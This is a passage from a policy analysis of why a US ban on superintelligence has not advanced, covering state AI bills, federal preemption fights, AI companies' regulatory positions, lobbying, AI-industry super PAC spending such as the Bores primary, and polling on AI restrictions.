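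Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition on release and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also brought the law closer to California's SB 53, which several large companies had already accepted. But the final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers.

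In both states, legislators approved a strict bill despite the lobbying, and the governor then blocked or softened it. A governor can be the easiest person to persuade, since one signature matters more than any legislator's vote, and a governor with national ambitions may want donors and a reputation for being friendly to business. President Trump already opposes a federal ban, so he could veto the Sanders and Casar bill even if companies didn't lobby him.

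Neither state bill would have stopped a company from trying to build superintelligence. The provisions closest to a ban were the prohibitions on releasing dangerous models, and neither prohibition became law. A ban would threaten the companies far more than these bills did. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about SB 1047, but both would probably oppose a law that ended their most ambitious research, so the lobbying against it would probably be heavier.

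### The attempt to override the states

Many AI companies prefer one federal standard to 50 state ones. A federal law that preempted, or overrode, state laws on the same matter would give them that. If Congress preempted state laws without setting strict standards of its own, the companies would also escape most regulation.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax bill. Not all the companies supported it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei criticized the proposal in those words and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. State attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors also objected. Senators tried to save the halt by shortening it to five years, but the compromise failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt from the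 bill.

The vote exaggerates how unpopular the halt was, because Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he saw it would lose. The result was still a serious defeat for an industry that had the president and the leaders of both chambers on its side. Some opponents wanted to protect children or musicians and had no particular interest in superintelligence. A company can answer one group of critics more easily than a coalition with different complaints.

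Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed again in December 2025. Later that month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House also asked Congress for legislation. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* said the White House proposal faced "an uphill climb". In October 2026 the industry produced its own draft, which would preempt certain state laws and let the federal government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams (2026). At the end of November, supporters of preemption were still looking for a bill that could pass.

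Lobbying seems to work better at stopping laws than at passing them, and not only on AI. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 federal policy issues over four years. They found that the side with more resources often failed to win, and that on most issues policy did not change at all. When the companies opposed SB 1047, they were trying to stop a law and needed only a veto. To pass preemption, they needed a majority in both chambers. A ban would be a new law, so its opponents would again have the advantage of trying to stop one.

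A broad federal preemption law would also stop states from prohibiting superintelligence on their own. A ban in California would be important because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Technology companies have failed to get such a law, so states can still try to pass a ban, although none has come close.

### Where the companies stand

None of the leading AI companies supports the Sanders and Casar ban, but they disagree about almost everything short of it.

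Anthropic has asked for the most detailed restrictions. Until 2026 it mostly supported transparency laws, but in June of that year it proposed that independent experts test the most capable models and that a government agency be able to block or withdraw dangerous ones. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

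Amodei went further in an essay published on 30 November 2026, asking Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by law. Under his proposal, a newly trained frontier model could not help to develop more advanced models for 60 to 90 days, and an official agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way, with an exception for safety research. The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

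If AI became so good at research that each model could design and train its successor in a day, there could be 365 generations in a year without a waiting period. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about 24, a 60-day wait to 6 and a 90-day wait to 4. Waiting periods would therefore slow such rapid self-improvement a great deal, but they would have much less effect if each generation took several months anyway. Older models could also continue research while the newest one waited. This may be why Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's rules.

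Amodei rejected a pause or a ban as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build it safely. Casar replied the same day that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and that his bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

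The limits OpenAI prefers would rise as safety techniques improve, so they also leave room to keep building more capable systems. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", LaCasse reports. However, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, which generally opposes AI regulation. Brockman may be acting for himself, but legislators could reasonably wonder whether he or Lehane represents OpenAI's position.

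Others resist even a slowdown. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, has long publicly opposed AI regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs a small AI video company, wrote that Amodei's plan puts too much trust in the officials who would hold a kill switch, and that large companies with plenty of lawyers would write the rules to keep out competitors. Google has not publicly rejected the plan, but Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google executive said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement.

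Because of the disagreement, officials can no longer dismiss restrictions as the idea of people who dislike technology. But the disagreement also gives cautious legislators a moderate position that sounds responsible. They can agree with the head of Anthropic that AI is dangerous and then quote him to explain why they will not support a ban.

### How milder rules can displace a ban

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board oversight and external audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

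Such an accord could defeat a ban without changing anyone's mind about superintelligence. In a hypothetical committee of 21 members, eight want a ban, seven would prefer audits but would rather have a ban than nothing, and six want neither. If the only choice is between a ban and nothing, the ban wins 15 to 6. If the seven believe that the accord already provides audits, they vote against the ban, and it loses 13 to 8.

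The real committee may look quite different. Few members supported the Sanders and Casar bill before the accord, and none is known to have dropped it afterwards. The accord is more likely to affect undecided members, who can now say that Congress should wait to see whether the companies keep their promises. That wait could last years if nobody has set a date for judging the results. Drafting and negotiating a milder law would also take up the time of the few staff who understand AI.

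In March 2025, according to Exame, OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from regulation. A company that made such an offer might sincerely want to cooperate, but it would also have reason to avoid rules it couldn't opt out of.

Milder rules can also make a ban easier to adopt later. Mandatory audits would provide some of the inspectors and records that a ban would need, and a partial limit can be expanded into a full one, as happened under the ozone treaty. Whether a milder rule helps probably depends mostly on whether it has legal force and a way to become stricter. The accord has no legal force, while Amodei's proposal would be legally binding and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before going further.

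Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubt that even this would help. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator that judged models one by one would approve some dangerous ones. The companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If Westover and Sheffield are right, a law that is strict on paper could be worse than the accord, because the public would have more reason to trust it.

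Anthropic can fairly claim to have asked for more regulation than any legislature has enacted. It supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, and it opposed the ten-year halt on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. Its proposed thresholds would exempt small firms, which partly answers Le Pogam's objection, though a growing company would face the costs as soon as it crossed the thresholds. The companies can also reasonably argue that legislators need their expertise, because few outsiders know how frontier models are trained.

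Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". According to Bullock, the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported is the industry draft from October. That draft gives only a narrow power to block models, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's call in June for an agency that could stop any model with an unacceptable risk. Bullock thinks the company's explanation is that supporting the draft was a mistake, which he does not find plausible. He proposes that someone write the federal bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, so this could soon be tested in the new Congress.

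### Capture, or help for allies

Regulatory capture occurs when the body that is supposed to regulate an industry ends up serving it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, because a rule usually matters more to a few companies than to any ordinary voter, so the companies work harder to influence it.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how regulatory capture might happen in AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems governments discuss and which solutions they consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The study did not measure how often any of these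 channels had changed a decision.

A government that invests in an industry, buys from it and takes its advice may come to see a threat to the industry as a threat to itself. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council for AI. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says that AI companies lobby for government support as well as against regulation.

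But Trump did not need a captured regulator to oppose a ban, and no federal agency currently licenses frontier models. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a department to do this. The department would need staff who understand the models, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies or used to. Supporters of the ban therefore have reason to worry about capture too, especially since the department would decide when the pause on advanced AI could end.

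In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. Legislators have many goals and limited time, so free research and drafting let them do more about the goals they share with the lobbyist. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with allies, which would be odd if their job were to convert opponents. Michael Beckel of Issue One similarly told Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives".

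The quarterly figures in the table add up to about $18 million, or roughly $134,000 a year for each member of Congress, which might pay for one experienced aide in every office. The companies spend much of it on other subjects, such as child safety and energy, and direct it to the offices where it will be most useful. A senator who already believes that a ban would help China can get polished arguments and a list of local employers who agree, while one inclined to support a ban has much less help, mainly from small groups such as ControlAI.

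On this account, lobbying would explain why opponents of a ban are better prepared and why sympathetic members do so little, but not why most members oppose or ignore a ban. The rise in spending in 2026 is also consistent with this. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Project On Government Oversight that the companies were spending more because the public was demanding regulation. If so, the spending is partly a response to political pressure, and its size is a poor measure of lobbying's effect.

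The two accounts are compatible, because help for allies can determine which bills advance even if nobody changes sides, but they imply different remedies. If the main problem is capture, Congress should restrict who can advise the government or move between government and company jobs. If the main problem is that legislators depend on companies for technical help, Congress should employ more experts of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment gave members independent advice on scientific questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

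## Super PACs and the threat of election spending

Campaign spending can change who holds office, or make legislators fear losing their seats. AI companies and their investors put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 congressional elections. Critics say the largest group, which attacked only one candidate, wanted to frighten members of Congress away from regulating AI.

### How one defeat can influence many votes

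A super PAC may raise and spend without limit as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Candidates have no such freedom. In 2026 a candidate for Congress could accept at most $3,500 from each individual donor for each election, so matching an $8 million attack would take about 2,300 donors who each gave the maximum. (Television stations charge candidates less than super PACs close to an election, so a candidate could manage with somewhat fewer.)

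Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many work with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which usually does not have to name its donors. If the nonprofit gives money to the super PAC, the public learns the nonprofit's name but not who the nonprofit's donors are.

A super PAC that opposes an AI bill can attack the bill's author over immigration or an old job, whichever does more damage, without mentioning the bill. Other legislators will know that the bill prompted the attack, even if voters never learn this.

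Suppose a group has $40 million and an effective attack costs $8 million, so it can afford five attacks. Each attack cuts the target's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the group picks its targets at random from the supporters of a bill it opposes.

| Supporters of the bill | Chance that the group attacks each one | Average cut in each one's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 points |
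| 5 | 100% | 10 points |
| 20 | 25% | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5 points |

A legislator has little to fear from super PACs as one of 100 supporters of a prohibition, but bears the whole risk as its only sponsor. The threat of spending therefore mainly deters whoever would go first, which in Granovetter's model can be enough to keep the rest silent.

The group might not have to spend the $40 million if legislators believe that it would. It therefore has good reason to announce a large budget and to choose a first target who is likely to lose anyway. The threat weakens if another group pays to defend the targets, or if voters dislike the attacker more than the target.

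### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

The AI groups took this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto companies and their committees supplied nearly half of all corporate money in the 2024 elections, according to Public Citizen figures reported in Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025). Their main super PAC, Fairshake, helped friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few critics. Early in 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, who lost in the primary. It then spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost that November. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes this spending as a message to other politicians not to cross the industry.

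The next Congress was much friendlier to crypto. In 2025 it passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a steady value. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it.

Fairshake's reputation may be greater than its effect on voters. Brown lost by about 4 points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he could easily have lost even if the crypto industry had spent nothing against him. He ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The national mood had turned against Republicans by then, and that mood probably mattered more than the money in both years.

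Crypto was also an easier cause than AI. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, points out that only a small minority of Americans own any. Few voters would notice if a politician dropped an objection to crypto. Many more people have opinions about AI, so a politician who gives way to the industry may lose votes.

### The AI networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with Fairshake's plan and one of its strategists. It supports candidates who favour a single national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. It passes money to two other committees, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who support data centres. The network also includes a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which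 campaigns against stricter regulation and does not disclose its donors.

Four people gave about 93% of the $80.8 million in disclosed money the network raised. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page compiled from FEC records, shows $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna.

The network has claimed much more. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Unpaid pledges probably explain part of the difference, and undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit may also contribute. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the network had more than $70 million in the bank at the beginning of 2026, but Leading the Future's FEC filing,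 *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $39.3 million for the lead committee on 1 January. Affiliates may have held some of the rest. A legislator deciding whether to risk an attack would have heard the larger figures.

According to the filing, the lead committee had taken in $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz by the end of March and given $10 million to other committees. It still had $51.1 million, enough to pay for six attacks at $8.2 million each.

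Meta has its own super PACs, which focus on state elections. It planned to spend $45 million through the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million through a committee in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By 22 June it had spent only $1.9 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned online tracker that may have missed some state-level spending.

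The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger regulation. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it in late 2025. It also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values, and a nonprofit called Public First Action. The nonprofit raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

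*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because a group that receives $40 million for its other work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, critics suspect that the policies Anthropic pays to promote would benefit its business.

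| Network | Money raised | Spent for or against candidates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | $37.3 million | A national framework that overrides state AI laws |
| Public First (super PACs only, to 9 July) | $9.2 million | $20.8 million | More government oversight of AI |
| Meta's super PACs (spending to 22 June) | $65 million announced | $1.9 million | Less AI regulation by states |

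The first two rows come from FEC records. Public First's committees seem to have spent more than twice what they raised, probably because super PACs have to report campaign spending within a day or two but can report donations weeks later.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, joined in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It has promised to oppose other industry-backed candidates, so legislators who side with the AI companies now also face a threat of election spending, though a much smaller one.

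### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly with a master's degree in computer science, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary decides who represents it.

His platform went beyond his bill. He wanted mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, and contingency plans for AI, possibly including a kill switch. In April 2026 he proposed taxing the use of AI, and shares in the leading AI companies, to pay people who lost their jobs to it.

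The advertisements against him mostly concerned other things. According to Transformer, they attacked him for working at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, and for accepting donations from its employees. They also attacked the support he received from rival super PACs. The ad that Leading the Future ran at the same time for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

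Other AI money soon arrived to defend Bores, and news reports have added the sums together in different ways.

| What the total counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First), for Bores | Over $13 million |
| Those two networks together | $21.3 million |
| All super PACs concerned with AI safety, for Bores | Over $19 million |
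| All AI-related super PACs, on both sides | Over $27 million |

AI groups spent $27 million on the race, but more than two-thirds of it was meant to elect Bores. The industry spent only the $8.2 million to punish him. The total included $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and people connected to effective altruism.

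Bores lost on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished third with about 11%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

Leading the Future was only partly responsible for Bores's defeat. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million supporting Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. When Leading the Future entered the race, Bores's chance of winning was 10% on the prediction market Kalshi, and Lasher's was 61%.

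By the day before the election, Bores's chance had risen to 31% and Lasher's to 68%. Both gained because the other candidates faded, but Bores gained more. His chance against Lasher alone rose from about 14% to 31%. Polls also moved toward Bores, who trailed by nine points in April but by four or less in May, with some polls putting him ahead. The attack on him brought national attention, which may have helped him. The $19 million spent on his behalf is another plausible cause, although that money also came in response to the attack.

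The victory of his opponent, Lasher, did little to help the industry. In his speech that night, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). He had also promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, which would threaten AI companies' business more directly than the RAISE Act does.

The attack also lost Leading the Future donations, on top of the $8.2 million. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman dropped plans to give a further $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. He had given only $500,000, but his departure made it harder for the group to present itself as bipartisan.

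### The general election

After June the two networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge compared their spending with independent ratings of each contest and found that only 5% of it had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. He published the analysis on 29 October, five days before the election, so it missed some late spending.

AI super PACs' largest general-election expenditure was in South Carolina, where two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The $4.8 million was about 6% of the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on federal races in the cycle.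 If the seat counts as contested, the final share for contested races must have been somewhat above Sledge's 5%, though still small.

Graham's defeat does not prove that the money hurt her. Republicans lost across the country, and the group stepped in partly because she was already in trouble. It also spent more than $500,000 each on Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

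Even so, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, according to NDTV Profit, which published its count with two races still undecided. That 85% success rate partly reflects the group's choice of candidates, many of whom already held safe seats. When the group announced its support for Julia Letlow in Louisiana's Senate primary and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described both as front-runners.

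If 40 of the group's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40% chance, the group could expect about 41 wins (38 + 3.2) even if its money had no effect. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the success rate is weak evidence of influence. Public First won 10 of its 17 races, but it supported fewer safe candidates, so its lower success rate does not mean it was less influential.

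Primary results need the same caution. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, according to CNBC. The group told reporters it focused on primaries because money can do more there to make a candidate known. That is probably true, but a group that backs front-runners will also see most of its candidates win.

Spending totals for the whole cycle are also hard to compare. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, while FEC records show $37.3 million. The FEC figure covers advertising and similar spending for or against federal candidates, and it matches the roughly $27 million the network spent on primaries plus $10 million on the general election. The NDTV Profit figure presumably includes state races as well, such as more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship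 of Florida. Public First says it spent $63 million. Leading the Future spent money against only one candidate, Bores, on whom it spent $8.2 million.

### What research finds about campaign money

Political scientists have found it hard to show that money buys votes, either in elections or in Congress. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, the economist Steven Levitt (1994) studied House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that their appeal stayed roughly constant while their budgets changed. He found that spending had very little effect on the result, whichever candidate spent the money. Brown's two campaigns allow a similar comparison, although he faced different opponents.

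Advertising may matter more in primaries than in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left comparable ones alone. Its best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. It did find effects in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose their own party's candidate. This gives Leading the Future a reason to prefer primaries and legislators a reason to fear them.

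*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of how donations affect votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push members away from what the donor wanted. These studies mostly concern donations that the law caps at a few thousand dollars, so the findings may not apply to an $8 million attack. A threat that nobody carries out would not appear in the data at all.

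Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan try to account for such threats in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In their model, an interest group can threaten to give money to a candidate's opponent unless the candidate supports its policy. If the candidate agrees, the group doesn't donate to the opponent, so contribution records show only part of its influence. The model also predicts that groups with narrow interests will give mainly to candidates who are going to win comfortably, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's spending in safe seats fits this prediction, and on this view it was buying the goodwill of people who would be in Congress anyway.

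Goodwill can at least help a donor get a meeting. For a 2016 experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The group told some offices that the attendees would be donors, and told others only that they would be local constituents. Attendees described as donors were three to four times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a chief of staff. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

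### Whether the threat changed what lawmakers did

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, believes Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Her claim is plausible because the group spent more opposing Bores than it spent on any candidate it supported, even though he was only a state legislator with a small chance of reaching Congress. It is much less clear whether the group succeeded in intimidating lawmakers.

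The best evidence of success may come from New York. Hochul insisted on weakening the RAISE Act in December 2025, the month after Leading the Future named the bill's author as a target. But companies had been lobbying her against the bill since the legislature passed it, so she already knew their objections. She also signed the law, which she would not have done if she had feared the group above all.

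Other politicians do not seem to have been frightened. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, are two of the best-known legislators behind such measures. Both won House seats in November with Public First's support, and Leading the Future attacked neither. Their wins weaken any warning it meant to send that writing AI laws ends careers.

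The candidates who benefited from the spending did not reliably side with the donors, either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000, was closer to the group's position and stressed the need to preserve American innovation and competitiveness, though he may well have held that view before receiving the support.

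Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates limits on money in politics, told Scripps News before the election that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. He could still be right, because Leading the Future does not need a majority to block a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That means 41 senators can stop a bill, and a few Democrats grateful for the group's support could be enough. The same rule makes it hard for Leading the Future to get the national framework it wants passed.

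Timing is a stronger reason not to give super PACs much of the blame for Congress's silence on superintelligence. In March 2023, scientists asked governments to be ready to impose a moratorium, and hardly any members of Congress took up the idea in the two years before Leading the Future existed. Fear of a super PAC cannot explain their silence in those years, though it might explain why some members stayed silent afterwards, when the warnings had become more respectable.

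If fear of election spending keeps legislators from supporting AI restrictions, it should affect who speaks up in 2027. Senators who won six-year terms in November do not face voters again until 2032, whereas House members could face a well-funded primary opponent in early 2028. If senators are much more willing to support restrictions than House members of the same party and state, fear of election spending would be one likely reason. If there is no difference, that fear probably was not the main obstacle.

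The attack on Bores also made AI regulation a bigger political issue. Few people outside New York had heard of the RAISE Act or its author before November 2025, but by June the race was a national story. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* quotes Bores, after the general election, as saying that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry is "kryptonite for a campaign". Bores is not neutral, and anger about data centres would have grown without him. But the industry wanted legislators to stop talking about AI, and its attack gave them a story that made the industry look bad.

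### What the money was not about

The networks spent this money fighting over how strictly to regulate AI and whether federal law should override state law, not over whether to ban superintelligence. Leading the Future opposed only Bores, whose platform, as Transformer describes it, did not include a ban. It therefore spent nothing on attacks against Sanders, Casar, Ansari or El-Sayed, although it could have hurt a supporter of a ban indirectly by helping a rival.

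That restraint may only be due to timing. Nearly all the primaries were over when Sanders and Casar published their bill, and Sanders was not on the ballot. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028. A ban would cost its donors far more than the RAISE Act could, so they would have a much stronger reason to pay for attacks if the bill seemed likely to pass.

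A sponsor of the ban might also have fewer defenders than Bores did. Most of the money that helped him came from Public First, whose largest donor, Anthropic, opposes a ban. Public First has other donors and could still help, and Guardrails Alliance might too. But a legislator who counted on $19 million of friendly advertising because of the Bores race would be taking a considerable risk. A member who supports audits and incident reports can expect one side of the AI industry to pay for a defence against the other, but a member who wants to stop both from building superintelligence may have to raise the money in donations of $3,500.

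## Why public support has not moved most lawmakers

A legislator could safely ignore a hostile super PAC if enough voters would reward support for a ban. Polls offer mixed evidence that they would. In September 2026, 68% of likely voters polled by Data for Progress supported the Sanders and Casar proposal, but in a different poll that June, only 21% of voters preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards. Even people who want a ban may care more about other issues when they vote.

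### How the question changes the answer

Several of the pollsters had a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) in the same month as its Statement on Superintelligence, and presumably paid for it. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), warns of catastrophic risks from superintelligence and has a sister organisation that campaigns on AI policy. Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported its poll in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

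Other polls come from organisations that do not campaign on AI. They include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Politico survey described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Public First, the London firm that ran Politico's survey, is unrelated to the super PAC network of the same name. Bryson Gillette also ran a survey in 2026, reported in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

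| Pollster and date | Sample | Position | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development | 48% |
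| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban more powerful AI rather than set mandatory standards | 21% |

Support for prohibition is lowest in surveys that offer a milder option. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow AI down. In the 2025 survey, 34% said that superhuman AI should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Future of Life Institute adds them to the 30% who said "never" and reports a total of 64%.

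That sum is reasonable, because both groups oppose building superhuman AI now. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to the Future of Life Institute. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible". But that 95% includes about 11% who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, and others who were unsure.

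People also tend to agree with proposals put to them one at a time, even when the proposals conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, in the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Yet regulating advanced AI like ordinary software, which companies can mostly release without permission, was at least as popular as the pause.

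The AI Policy Institute avoided this problem by asking voters to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. At least 42% therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to standards.

The result suits the institute, which wants safeguards, and its question may understate support for banning superintelligence alone. The ban in the question would have stopped all systems more powerful than today's until research proved they were safe. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which as law would be a conditional ban on superintelligence. Senators can therefore accurately cite the poll in support of either a ban (82%) or audits (66%).

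British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 adults for ControlAI. It found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. At least 27% therefore wanted proof of safety but did not support a ban. Burnham's first guardrail might become a similar requirement if ministers enforced it.

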